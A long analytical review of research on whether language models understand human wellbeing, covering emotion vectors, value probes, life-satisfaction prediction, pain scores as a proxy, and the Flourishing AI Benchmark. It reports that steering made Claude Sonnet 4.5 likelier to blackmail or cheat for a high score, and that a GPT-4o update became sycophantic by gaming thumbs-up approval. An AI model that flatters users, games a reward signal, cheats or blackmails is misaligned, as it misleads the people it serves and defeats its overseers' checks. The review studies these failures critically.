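The gap in the first experiment is probably smaller than 0.37 against 0.97 suggests, because the human ceiling looks too high. Ten people wrote an average of 3.37 answers per noun, so people's shares for a noun rest on about 34 answers. Roughly a third of all answers concerned internal states, and chance alone would give a noun's share a typical error of about

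√(0.33 × 0.67 / 34) ≈ 0.08

The shares vary from noun to noun with a standard deviation of about 0.15, judging by what Harpaintner and colleagues report for groups of similar nouns. Chance then accounts for about 28% of that variation (0.08² / 0.15²), and two panels of ten people should correlate at about 0.7. This calculation treats the answers as independent, which is only roughly true. But panels of ten would probably not agree better than the roughly 30 people per word in the second experiment, where the researchers could measure the ceiling directly.

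On the same assumptions, one person's answers would correlate with a panel's at only about 0.4, which is close to the best model's score. That doesn't fully explain the models' low scores, since each model gave about 40 answers per noun and a person gives three or four. But if a model's ten runs were nearly identical, its answers were more like one person's repeated ten times than like ten people's. Even so, a lower ceiling on the correlation wouldn't explain why every model mentioned fewer internal states than people did.

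Translation may have added some errors. The English list of abstract nouns includes "present", which must mean the present time, but a model could easily interpret it as a gift. However, the second experiment used English instructions and words, and the models did no better.

Automated coding might also have affected the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agreed with an expert's labels 67% of the time, compared with 77% agreement between the two German coders. When the researchers coded the answers of three leading models by hand, the average score changed by only about 0.01. This suggests that careless mistakes had little effect, but the definitions also differed. The German coders counted descriptions of someone's character and evaluations of the concept as internal states. Flash-Lite's instructions left both out, so it might have counted an answer such as "stubborn" as a verbal association.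 This would exaggerate both differences the study reports. If the people who checked Flash-Lite also used the shorter definition, their check could not have revealed the problem.

The second experiment is less open to this objection, because its automated coder used the original categories and agreed with human labels more often than two human coders agreed with each other. However, its instructions told participants not to list whatever came to mind, because a word like "cat" can come to mind for "dog" without describing a dog. The experiment therefore tests how people and models choose useful clues, and gives only indirect evidence about what they think of first.

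The way developers train assistants is harder to rule out as an explanation. Developers had trained all 21 models to give helpful answers, so none was a base model, which has learned only to predict text. An assistant that has learned to explain "freedom" in neutral terms may do so even when someone asks for its first thoughts, whereas a student might think of the summer after her exams. The recent Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored only 0.16 on internal states in the first experiment, while the older Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.46. This hints that later training may matter, but the two models also differ in much else. Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it would be a better test. If the base model's lists were much closer to people's, the authors would be wrong to blame the gap on learning to predict text.

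Recchia and Jones (2012) warn in *The semantic richness of abstract concepts* that even people's lists are not a direct record of what they know about a concept, partly because some of that knowledge is hard to put into words.

The lack of a body could also contribute. According to *Development of Abstract Word Knowledge*, people rate abstract words as more closely tied to sensations inside the body than concrete words are, and emotion words explain only part of the difference. In *Emotional and Social Dimension of Abstract Concepts Meet with Interoception*, Mancano and Papagno (2026) stimulated the right anterior insula, a region involved in sensing the body, while people judged which abstract words were similar in meaning. People normally found this easier when the words had more to do with emotion, but the stimulation removed that advantage.

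However, the first experiment can't show whether models neglect bodily feelings. Harpaintner and colleagues classed "stomach ache", as a response to "hunger", as sensorimotor, and models gave a fairly normal share of sensorimotor answers. Sensations inside the body made up only 1.3% of people's answers. The internal states that models left out were mostly emotions, motives and thoughts, which people often write about.

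### Emotions that a story doesn't name

Other researchers have looked for emotions inside models using stories that never name the emotion. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sofroniew and colleagues did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and applies the method to two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

For each of 171 emotions, van der Ben and colleagues had a model write nine stories whose characters felt the emotion, without naming it. They fed the stories to the model under test and averaged its internal activity. They then removed the patterns that were also common in neutral stories, which left one list of numbers per emotion, called an emotion vector.

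The 171 vectors differed mainly in how pleasant the emotion was. Their positions along this main dimension correlated with people's ratings of pleasantness at 0.81 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at up to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. The correlation was weaker for arousal, which is how exciting or calming an emotion is. It was 0.66 in Claude. In the open models it depended a good deal on which model had written the stories, reaching 0.45 with Gemma's stories but no more than about 0.2 with Apertus's.

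*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found vectors that separated the emotions but were not arranged by pleasantness, so the organisation that Sofroniew and colleagues found may not appear in every model.

Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 with these vectors changed its preferences and made it more likely to use blackmail or to cheat its way to a high score. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) pushed a model's activity towards joy or anger, and three people who didn't know which text was which agreed that the tone had changed as intended. The joyful text was fluent, but the angry text was mostly garbled swearing.

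The stories show that models can respond internally to an emotion that the text implies but doesn't name. They are an easy case because each story is meant only to convey one emotion, and averaging over nine of them removes much of the noise. A real person might reveal her distress in half a sentence of a question about something else. The vectors are also not evidence that the models have experienced any of these emotions.

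### Probes for rest and satiety

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on human values, using six open models. Their ten values include two bodily needs, rest and satiety, as well as equality, courage and curiosity.

For each value, they trained a probe, which is a simple formula that gives a score to a model's internal activity *x* at each word:

score = max(0, *w* · *x* + *b*)

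Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the scores match labels for each word's relevance to the value. The researchers trained the probes only on abstract discussions of a value, then tested them on descriptions of events. In one example, children find a diary in an attic and spend hours working out its faded entries. A probe for curiosity should give this description a high score even though the word "curiosity" never appears.

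In all six models, each probe generally scored stories about its own value higher than stories about the other values. The probes also worked on the reasons a model gave for a decision. This suggests that a model connects what it has read about rest in general with particular cases of people resting or needing to.

GPT-4o wrote many of the texts and supplied the labels, so the probes may partly reflect its habits. The relevant training sentences also always name the value, so a probe can rely on closely related words. For example, a probe for satiety might respond to any mention of food. A text about someone too nauseated to eat her dinner would be a better test than one about a hungry man with a sandwich.

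Steering with the probes changed whether a model judged an event relevant to a value and which of two actions it chose, but had no clear effect on its judgements of abstract descriptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors, but the difference may instead come from how they chose the test cases. The models were already nearly certain about most of the abstract descriptions, which left little room for change, whereas for events the researchers had removed the cases where a model was very sure.

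### Distress that the user doesn't mention

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to shorten an email to her manager about changing her shifts. In the email, she mentions in passing that she wakes at three most nights and has given up her choir. If asked how she was doing, the assistant would probably say that she sounded exhausted and perhaps depressed. But the experiments on lists give some reason to doubt that it would mention this unprompted while shortening the email.

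That is still a guess, since writing four words about "exhaustion" is very different from replying to an exhausted person. Her email also contains clues that a single noun doesn't. And an assistant might recognise her distress but not mention it, because she asked for a shorter email and its training rewards doing what people ask.

Researchers could test this by giving assistants ordinary requests, some of which contain small signs of distress. They would count how often an assistant mentioned the problem in its reply, then ask it how the person behind each request was doing. If it did well only when asked, it would be able to apply the concept of wellbeing but often fail to do so unprompted. If it did badly on both tests, it would lack some of the knowledge. A probe for distress might help separate these cases, though its score would be hard to interpret if it also rose for cheerful messages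 about sleep. Doctors and friends should answer the same requests, because people miss such signs too, especially when busy.

The test would also need requests from people who are fine. An assistant that asks everyone about their sleep will notice more suffering, but it will also annoy people who only wanted help shortening an email, and they may stop reading its questions.

If assistants do well only when asked about wellbeing, developers could have them consider how the user is doing before each reply. This is easy to add and doesn't require a body. Doctors do something similar when they end an appointment by asking whether there is anything else, although patients may not say much if the doctor is already leaving.

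## Predicting which lives people find good

Ratings of single words are weak evidence of whether a model can judge how a whole life is going. Two large studies test this more directly, and their results seem to conflict. In one, models predicted how satisfied real people were with their lives less accurately than a simple statistical formula did. In the other, a newer model chose between pairs of life stories, and its choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Much of the conflict comes from what the researchers compared the models with.

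### Guessing satisfaction in 64 countries

In *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues had four models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B) predict how satisfied people said they were with their lives as a whole. The researchers took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey, which covers people's circumstances and beliefs as well as their life satisfaction. They turned 46 of each person's other answers into a short profile for the models to use. A profile might describe a woman in Brazil, aged 25 to 34, who finished secondary school, works full time, is in good health and rates her freedom 7 out of 10.

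For comparison, the researchers fitted a regression, which is a formula that adds up a contribution from each answer:

satisfaction ≈ *a* + *b*₁ × income + *b*₂ × health + …

They chose the weights (the *b*s) that best fitted 80% of the respondents, then tested the regression formula and the models on the remaining 20%. The formula's predictions were off by an average of 1.37 points, GPT-4o mini's and Llama's by 1.57, and Gemma's by 1.80.

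These errors are easier to interpret next to the error of someone who knew nothing about the respondents and gave everyone the average score. People's real ratings had a standard deviation of 2.28, according to an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025). If the ratings followed a bell curve, guessing the average for everyone would give a typical error of

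2.28 × √(2/π) ≈ 1.82

This estimate is rough because life satisfaction ratings don't quite follow a bell curve, but it suggests that GPT-4o mini and Llama achieved a little over half of the regression's improvement, and Gemma almost none.

Gemma's error came partly from guessing too low. Its guesses averaged 6.0, while people's ratings averaged 7.0. If it had guessed a point higher every time, its average error would probably have been about 1.6, close to that of the best other model. The instructions may have contributed to the low guesses, because the survey's scale ran from 1 to 10 but the researchers asked the models for a number from 0 to 10. A 7 on the survey's scale equals about 6.7 on the models' scale.

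All the methods did worst with people at the ends of the scale, particularly those who rated their satisfaction 4 or lower, and the models did so more than the regression. Some of this error is unavoidable. A profile doesn't mention that a man's wife left him last week, so a sensible guess for him is close to the average for men like him. Guesses should therefore vary less than the real ratings, which had a standard deviation of 2.28. Judging by the regression's error, good guesses from these profiles would have a standard deviation of about 1.5. The models' guesses had standard deviations between 1.07 and 1.36, so they varied too little, though by less than a comparison with the real ratings suggests. A health service that used such guesses to look for unhappy people would still miss many of the unhappiest.

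The earlier version of the paper presented language models as a promising, cheap alternative to surveys. The published version (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2025) reports the same errors but concludes that models are "not valid or ethical substitutes" for asking people.

### Which facts the models weighed wrongly

To find out where the errors came from, Pataranutaporn and colleagues fitted the same kind of regression to the models' guesses and compared the weights with those for people's real ratings. The models usually got the direction of each effect right, predicting lower satisfaction, for instance, for people who were ill or out of work. But they exaggerated the difference, much as doctors tend to exaggerate how much a disability harms their patients.

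The models also gave too much weight to education and to how important a person thought democracy was, though in the earlier version Claude was an exception on education. They gave too little weight to income and to how free people felt. In the survey, satisfaction rises steeply from the second step of the income scale to the tenth, and more steeply in poorer countries, where extra money presumably buys more of what people need. The models predicted a gentler rise that was nearly the same in rich and poor countries.

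The researchers think the models miss the psychological harm of having little control over one's life. They may be right, but people rate both their freedom and their satisfaction out of ten. Someone who is in a good mood, or who likes giving high numbers, may rate both generously, which would strengthen the link between the two answers without making freedom any more important to wellbeing. A regression fitted to the survey picks up these habits, but a model that treats "7/10" as a plain fact about a woman's freedom does not.

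A similar doubt applies to the differences between countries. After adjusting for income, health, work and other factors, people in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were more satisfied than people in the United States, while those in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe were much less satisfied. The adjusted differences from the United States ranged from 2.1 points lower to 1 point higher. The differences the models predicted mostly stayed within half a point in either direction, and Llama's within 0.2, even though every profile named the country.

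The researchers argue that these differences are real because they recur across surveys. Recurring differences can't be random error, but people in different countries, like patients and healthy people, may use the scale differently. A model that ignores this could predict Mexicans' ratings badly without being wrong about their wellbeing. Still, scale habits are unlikely to explain all of Ethiopia's two-point deficit.

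The models' errors were larger in countries that were poorer, more unequal or less connected to the internet. This fits the explanation that the models learned mostly from text written by and about people in rich countries.

### Unicorn voices and dinosaur companions

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also suspected that the models' predictions depended on which facts are often mentioned together in text. People often mention education alongside success, so a model might overestimate education's effect on satisfaction even if surveys find little effect after controlling for income and health. To test this, the researchers invented facts about people that could not have appeared in any model's training data.

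They used four sets of seven statements. In one set, a person listens to unicorn voices every day, hears messages from mythical beings, detects whispers from fairy friends, senses the secrets of legendary beings, befriends creatures that speak riddles, keeps an ancient dragon as a pet, or has a dinosaur companion. The order came from a standard measure of similarity. Another model turns each statement into a long list of numbers, and the similarity of two lists **a** and **b** is

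(**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

The researchers then gave the models fake research papers about the two ends of each set. One paper might report that people who hear unicorn voices are more satisfied, and another that people with dinosaur companions are less satisfied. None of the papers mentioned the five statements in between. The researchers added one of the seven statements to the profiles of people from the survey and had the models guess how satisfied those people were.

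GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama predicted gradually higher satisfaction the closer a person's statement was to unicorn voices. The slope reversed when the researchers swapped the papers' findings, and fake papers on unrelated subjects produced no slope. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction as the other models', but too slightly to distinguish from no effect.

The researchers conclude that models extend what they read according to similarity of language, without conceptual understanding. The experiment supports the claim about similarity well, but the lack of understanding doesn't follow, because a person would probably do the same. Someone who had read that unicorn voices make people happier, and knew nothing else relevant, could reasonably guess that whispers from fairies do too. Doctors reason like this when they expect a new drug to share the side effects of its close relatives.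 The experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would have kept their guesses flat, as the researchers assume they should.

With statements about dragons, there is also only similarity to reason from. A harder test would use phrases that are close in wording but have very different consequences, such as living near a hospital and living in one. A model that predicted about the same effect for both would be relying on wording rather than understanding.

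In a final experiment, the researchers tried to correct one of Claude's errors. Claude had guessed that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe were about as satisfied as similar Americans or more satisfied, but they were much less satisfied. The researchers added a sentence to Claude's instructions saying that people in sub-Saharan Africa tend to report lower satisfaction than people in many other regions. Claude's guesses for all four countries then fell below its guesses for the United States, and its errors for those countries shrank considerably but did not disappear.

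This shows that a model can use a finding it is given, but this finding was close to being the answer. It indicated which way Claude should move its guesses for a whole region, but didn't explain why people there were less satisfied or how a Kenyan farmer's life differs from an Ethiopian farmer's. The sentence also changed Claude's guesses for Latin America, which it didn't mention, and the weight Claude gave to individual facts such as income. The researchers tried this only with Claude, which they picked because it seemed the least likely of the four models to apply a correction where it didn't belong.

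### Choosing between two finished lives

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), the economists Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues gave people and models pairs of life stories and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" Each story was several paragraphs long and followed someone from birth to death. In a pair they published as an illustration, one story is about a married pastor with a household income of $124,000 who enjoys mountain biking, finds his work stressful, goes through a failed adoption and dies of cancer at 79. The other is about a folk musician who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, earns $83,000, never marries and dies of meningitis at 73. In the real pairs, both people were of the same sex.

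The researchers started with 28 basic stories that a research assistant drafted in 2022. They varied each person's income, age at death and year of death at random, and sometimes added a sentence about hardship at work or good health. American adults chose between pairs of the stories online in the spring of 2025. After excluding people who rushed or seemed to be using AI, the researchers had 29,748 choices from 2,907 people, whom they weighted to resemble the US population. They gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, with an instruction to answer as an adult American. The model answered once immediately and once after writing out its reasoning. The human results were not yet public, so the model can't have learned them in training.

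| | Another person | GPT-5.4, immediate | GPT-5.4, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Share of choices matched | 61% | 66% | 68% |

The two rows contain the same information, because when the two options are about equally popular, the correlation is the share of matches minus the share of mismatches.

People's choices were a poor guide to one another partly because they were a poor guide to themselves. When the same person saw the same pair again about four weeks later, she made the same choice only 74% of the time, a correlation of 0.49. Abdel Haq and colleagues suppose that people pick at random with some probability *ν* and otherwise follow a stable preference. Two answers from the same person are then related only if neither was random, so

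correlation = (1 − *ν*)², which gives *ν* = 1 − √0.49 = 0.30

On this estimate, people answered as if at random about 30% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so less than 10% of the time.

People also have different tastes. With the random answers removed, the researchers estimate that 80% of people prefer the more popular life in a typical pair and 20% prefer the other. Suppose everyone answered perfectly consistently. Two people chosen at random would still agree only

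0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

of the time, while a list of the more popular answers would match people 80% of the time. As with the word ratings, a model that has learned what most people like can therefore beat another person without understanding anyone.

Because of the random answers, even a perfect list would match people's choices only about 71% of the time. GPT-5.4 matched 66% to 68% of them, which is close to that limit. It identified the more popular life in an estimated 86% of pairs when it answered immediately and 92% when it reasoned first, although the margin of error is about 24 points either way.

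The people in this comparison were also saying which life they would like for themselves, so this study, like the one of life satisfaction, includes no human predictions. If the researchers had asked which life most Americans would choose, a person who disliked touring might have set aside her own preference and done better than 61%.

### What GPT-5.4 thinks a longer life is worth

A list of popular answers would not reveal how people weigh one good thing against another. Because Abdel Haq and colleagues varied income and length of life at random, they could also estimate how much income people would give up for more years, and whether GPT-5.4 would make the same trade. They divided the effect of each feature on choices by the effect of income:

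value of a feature = effect of the feature on choices / effect of income on choices

When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, length of life affected its choices 1.84 times as strongly as it affected people's, and income 1.27 times as strongly. Relative to income, it therefore valued a longer life about 1.45 times as highly as people did. The researchers could make this comparison with reasonable precision for only two features.

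| GPT-5.4's valuation compared with people's | Immediate answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 44% higher | 126% higher |
| Hardship at work | 32% lower | 75% higher |

The researchers point out that the immediate answers are within 50% of people's valuations and that the differences could be due to chance. But the estimates are imprecise. The true gap for length of life could be anything from slightly below zero to about 90%, so GPT-5.4 could be valuing extra years at nearly twice what people do. Reasoning made the model better at predicting choices but apparently worse at weighing years against money, which the researchers suggest may depend more on intuition than on deliberation.

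The evidence is stronger for the parts of the stories the researchers didn't vary, such as marriages, friendships, careers and how people died. These parts contain most of what makes a life good or bad. The researchers estimated how much each of the 28 basic stories was worth to people in income, apart from the features they had varied, and did the same for the model. Although the model was trained on text and has no life of its own, it ranked the stories much as Americans did. The model's immediate answers accounted for 84% of the differences between stories in people's valuations, and the size of the differences matched almost exactly.

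GPT-5.4 also showed hints of the errors in the 64-country study. Reasoning led it to give income less weight, relative to a longer life, than people did. Both versions of the model also responded several times more strongly than people to a sentence about good health, such as one saying a musician "was seldom ill" before her final illness. People's response to those sentences was too small to measure reliably, so the size of this difference is very uncertain.

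### Swapping the comparisons

GPT-5.4 is newer and more capable than the four models in the 64-country study, but this doesn't seem to fully explain the different results. Abdel Haq and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, one of those four, which had done worse than a regression in the 64-country study. On the life stories, its choices had a correlation of 0.26 with people's, well below GPT-5.4's but no worse than the 0.22 between two people.

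What would have happened if the two studies had exchanged comparisons? In the 64-country study, the nearest equivalent to another person's choice is the satisfaction of someone whose answers to all 46 other questions are identical. Each of the two people would differ from what is typical for that profile by about 1.37 points on average, if the regression is a good guide to what is typical. On the bell-curve assumption, they would then differ from each other by about

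√2 × 1.37 ≈ 1.94 points

All four models, even Gemma, predicted a person's satisfaction with smaller errors than her statistical twin did.

Data in the life-story study also point to the opposite result. A regression that predicts people's choices using only which two stories they saw, the order of the stories and the features the researchers varied explains 20% of the variation. This is equivalent to a correlation of √0.20, or about 0.45, compared with 0.36 for GPT-5.4. The regression had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to the same choices and it could give graded predictions, while GPT-5.4 had to pick one story. Without that advantage, the regression would probably still have matched GPT-5.4 or done slightly better.

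Newer models don't seem to have overtaken statistical methods on surveys either. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), 37 models filled in questionnaires about work as if they were particular Lithuanian employees. The researchers scored how well each set of answers reproduced the patterns in the real ones, such as which attitudes went together. The best model scored 0.81. A statistical method that used only other employees' answers scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.89. As in the 64-country study, the models' answers varied too little. Showing the models some real employees' answers didn't close the gap, so a lack of survey data can't be the only cause.

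It also helped GPT-5.4 that everyone in the life-story study was American. Models made their smallest errors about satisfaction in rich, well-connected countries, and the United States has probably contributed more to their training text than any other country. Repeating the study with life stories set in Ethiopia and Ethiopian respondents would show how much of GPT-5.4's success depends on this.

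The two studies also measure a good life differently. The first uses people's ratings of satisfaction with their own lives, while the second uses choices between stories, made by readers who are often healthy and dread illness. A model that exaggerates the harm of poor health could therefore look inaccurate when compared with patients' ratings and accurate when compared with healthy people's choices. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet be certain whether models recover people's preferences or reproduce their biases. The better measure depends partly on the theory of wellbeing, since a desire theorist has more reason than a hedonist to care what people choose.

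### From the average person to one patient

A doctor usually cares more about what her patient wants than about what most people want. Abdel Haq and colleagues tried to help GPT-5.4 predict what each respondent wanted by first telling it their age, sex, marital status and number of children, then adding their answers to eight questions about their attitudes. These questions seem directly relevant, asking, for example, how important it was to the respondent to live a long life and whether they would rather die than live with debilitating pain.

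The information hardly improved GPT-5.4's predictions. With all of it, the correlation with people's choices rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when the model answered immediately and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it reasoned first. The information changed the model's choices considerably, but made them worse about as often as better. The eight answers may do little to predict which story a person will pick, in which case nobody could have used them well. If the answers are informative, then the model can predict what Americans in general like but not how the preferences of an American who fears pain differ.

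Examples of a patient's past choices might be more useful than her general attitudes. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave GPT-4 a series of choices between two cancer treatments, which differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost to the patient. Given 28 of a patient's choices, the model predicted 20 others with about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then levelled off. The model did better when the treatments differed more obviously.

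The researchers generated these 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people who had had cancer. The test therefore shows that GPT-4 can pick up a pattern in choices, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-4 can follow a real patient whose fears and hopes change within days. In a later project, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the same team describes the 70% as accuracy for average choices, in data where patients had similar preferences. It was still unclear whether models can predict the choices of individuals who differ from one another.

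Cheng and colleagues compare GPT-4's accuracy with that of surrogates, the people, often relatives, who decide for patients who can't decide for themselves. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a systematic review that put surrogates' accuracy at 68%. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies of dementia and other brain conditions, gives a median of 71%.

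The figures are similar, but they come from different tasks. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates separately answered the same hypothetical questions. Over 90% of the scenarios concerned life-sustaining treatment, such as a ventilator after a major stroke. Surrogates had to judge whether a husband or mother would want to go on living in that state, without seeing 28 of the patient's recent answers to similar questions. A fair comparison would give the relatives and the model the same information about the same real patients.

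Relatives share the patient's kind of body and often much of his life, yet as surrogates they were wrong about a third of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law. A wife may know that her husband hated every day he spent in hospital, information a model would lack unless someone supplied it, but she may also project her own wishes onto him. She could use a model to learn what most people in his condition say they would want, but she would still have to judge whether he was like most people.

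## Pain scores, user approval and flourishing benchmarks as stand-ins for wellbeing

A model that perfectly predicted what a patient wanted might still not try to provide it. Doctors can also know what is good for someone without aiming at it, especially when their rewards depend on a proxy, a measurable substitute for what one cares about. American hospitals used pain scores as a proxy, and OpenAI used people's ratings of ChatGPT. Since 2025, researchers have scored AI systems on how well they support human flourishing, and developers could optimize for those scores too.

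### Two decades of pain scores

In 1996 James Campbell of the American Pain Society proposed adding pain to the four vital signs that nurses routinely record: temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure. Staff would regularly ask patients to rate their pain, usually from 0 to 10, and write the number beside the other four. *Pain as the fifth vital sign* explains that, under this proposal, clinicians should accept what patients report and act on it. This was a sensible response to doctors who overlooked pain or didn't believe patients who reported it.

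Large institutions soon took up the idea of pain as "the fifth vital sign." The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American veterans, made pain treatment a national priority in 1998. Its strategy required routine pain screening, according to *U.S. Military veterans and the opioid overdose crisis*. In 1999 it adopted the slogan, and California passed a law on assessing and treating pain. In 2000 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued standards that brought pain scales into recovery rooms and set an acceptable score for discharge, according to *Recent advances in acute pain management*.

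Once a pain score helps decide when a patient can leave, staff have a reason to lower it. Opioids such as morphine and oxycodone do this quickly, but they also make people drowsy and can cause addiction. A patient given a large enough dose may rate his pain 1 and be unable to keep his eyes open.

The campaign lost its official backing in the 2010s. The American Medical Association and the American Academy of Family Physicians dropped the slogan in 2016, and the Joint Commission removed it from its recommendations. Hospitals then had until January 2018 to meet new Joint Commission requirements. According to *Cancer pain assessment and management*, numerical scales alone are inadequate under these requirements, which emphasize how pain affects what a patient can do. By that standard, a woman who rates her pain 5 but can walk to the bathroom may be doing better than the drowsy man. The paper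 also describes a movement to stop tying payments for care to patients' reports of pain control.

### Whether the scores helped or harmed

*Cancer pain assessment and management* reports that many researchers have failed to show that routine scoring improved pain treatment. In one such study, published in 2006, Richard Mularski and colleagues compared records from a veterans' clinic before and after it introduced the scores, and found no improvement in how doctors assessed or treated pain. About half of the patients who reported substantial pain got no new treatment for it at that visit.

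*Pain is vital in resuscitation in trauma* takes a more favourable view of pain scales. It accepts that a single number gives an incomplete picture of pain but says that the scales contribute to better treatment. These findings are compatible, because a score can help a doctor who wants to know whether the last dose worked but can't help a patient whose doctor never looks at it.

How far the campaign contributed to the opioid epidemic is also in dispute. *At a Crossroads* states that opioid prescribing increased in response to the campaign. But Purdue Pharma launched its oxycodone pill, OxyContin, at about the same time and advertised it as "less prone to abuse", as *Pills and the damage done* points out. Purdue pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors about this. *Pain Medication in Chronic Low Back Pain* concludes that the campaign alone can't explain the enormous rise in oxycodone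 sales between 1996 and 2010.

The two causes are hard to separate because drug companies cited the campaign's slogan in their marketing. *The rising tide of opioid use and abuse* reports that the industry also funded some of the Joint Commission's teaching material, or had people on its payroll write it. To estimate the campaign's own effect well, researchers would need to compare hospitals that received the same marketing but introduced the scores at different times.

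Every nurse and doctor who recorded these scores had presumably felt pain. A nurse looking at the drowsy man could see that he was not well, whatever number he gave. She might still have written down 1, because her hospital's inspectors would check the number. Her own experience of pain may even have made her too willing to give opioids, since someone who knows how pain feels will want to stop it, and opioids do stop it at first.

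Dropping the slogan didn't settle how doctors should use patients' reports of pain. In interviews for *Inpatient pain assessment and decision-making in internal medicine and general surgery residents*, trainee doctors struggled to treat pain as a vital sign because it is subjective. They commonly looked to the other vital signs for more objective evidence, which the researchers consider potentially problematic. A patient can be in severe pain with a normal pulse, so a doctor who trusts the pulse over the patient's report repeats the mistake Campbell wanted to correct.

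### How thumbs-up ratings changed GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting evaluators' quirks so that their answers look better without actually improving.

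The company explained the failure twice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, says that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from three days later, describes how the company scores a model's answers during training. The score combines several reward signals, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In its simplest form, the combined reward would be

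reward = *w*₁ × correctness + *w*₂ × safety + *w*₃ × user approval + …

where each *w* is the weight of one signal. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, but invented numbers show why they matter. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he is putting his savings into his brother-in-law's restaurant. A candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has 20% of the weight, the candid reply wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If approval has 50%, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The model knows just as much about restaurants either way.

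The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-up also comes too early to be a good guide to wellbeing. The man can press the button as soon as he has read the reply, months before he finds out how the restaurant is doing.

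Testing before the launch didn't catch the problem. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. This test measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to pass.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because users had liked it. OpenAI now calls that decision "the wrong call". Its published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. It had also worked with MIT on a trial of chatbot use that measured loneliness, time spent with other people and emotional dependence, among other outcomes (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025). But OpenAI did not yet include this kind of research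 in its process for approving updates.

### OpenAI's changes and later measurements

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to elicit them had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. Many users complained that they missed GPT-4o, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers.

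Like users, the experts in *When AI Gives Advice* preferred the older model. They compared advice from language models with the most popular advice on Reddit, and rated GPT-4o above GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. The paper's two studies had only 210 participants in total, but they suggest that GPT-5 lost some warmth or usefulness along with the flattery. If so, a company that watches its ratings will feel pressure to restore some of the flattery.

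Long-term satisfaction should be a better target than a thumbs-up because people have had time to regret bad advice, but it is still a proxy for wellbeing. Someone can be happy for years with a chatbot that takes her side in every quarrel and not notice that she sees less of her sister.

### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

Another approach is to score a model's advice against an account of what makes a life go well. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark and tested 28 models on 1,229 questions. Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other religious organisations, directed the work, with the AI firm Valkyrie Intelligence and the Bible publisher Biblica.

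Six of the benchmark's seven dimensions come from Harvard's Human Flourishing Program: character, close relationships, happiness, meaning, health and financial stability. The researchers added the seventh, faith, partly because of studies by the Barna Group, which researches faith and culture. The Harvard program's director, Tyler VanderWeele, sees religious community as a path to flourishing but not as one of its main components.

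More than three-quarters of the questions have a correct answer, and many of these come from existing tests on subjects such as anatomy, philosophy and world religions. For the rest, the model gives advice and a second model, called the judge, scores it. The judge acts as an expert on the dimension being tested and answers yes-or-no questions about the advice, such as whether someone could act on it. Harmful advice and replies that avoid the question get 0. Judges for other dimensions also score the advice if they find it relevant to theirs.

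Each dimension therefore has three component scores, one for correct answers, one for advice on its own questions and one for advice on other dimensions' questions. The benchmark combines them with a geometric mean, which a single low number pulls down sharply. For OpenAI's o3 on faith, the result is

∛(74 × 43 × 25) ≈ 43

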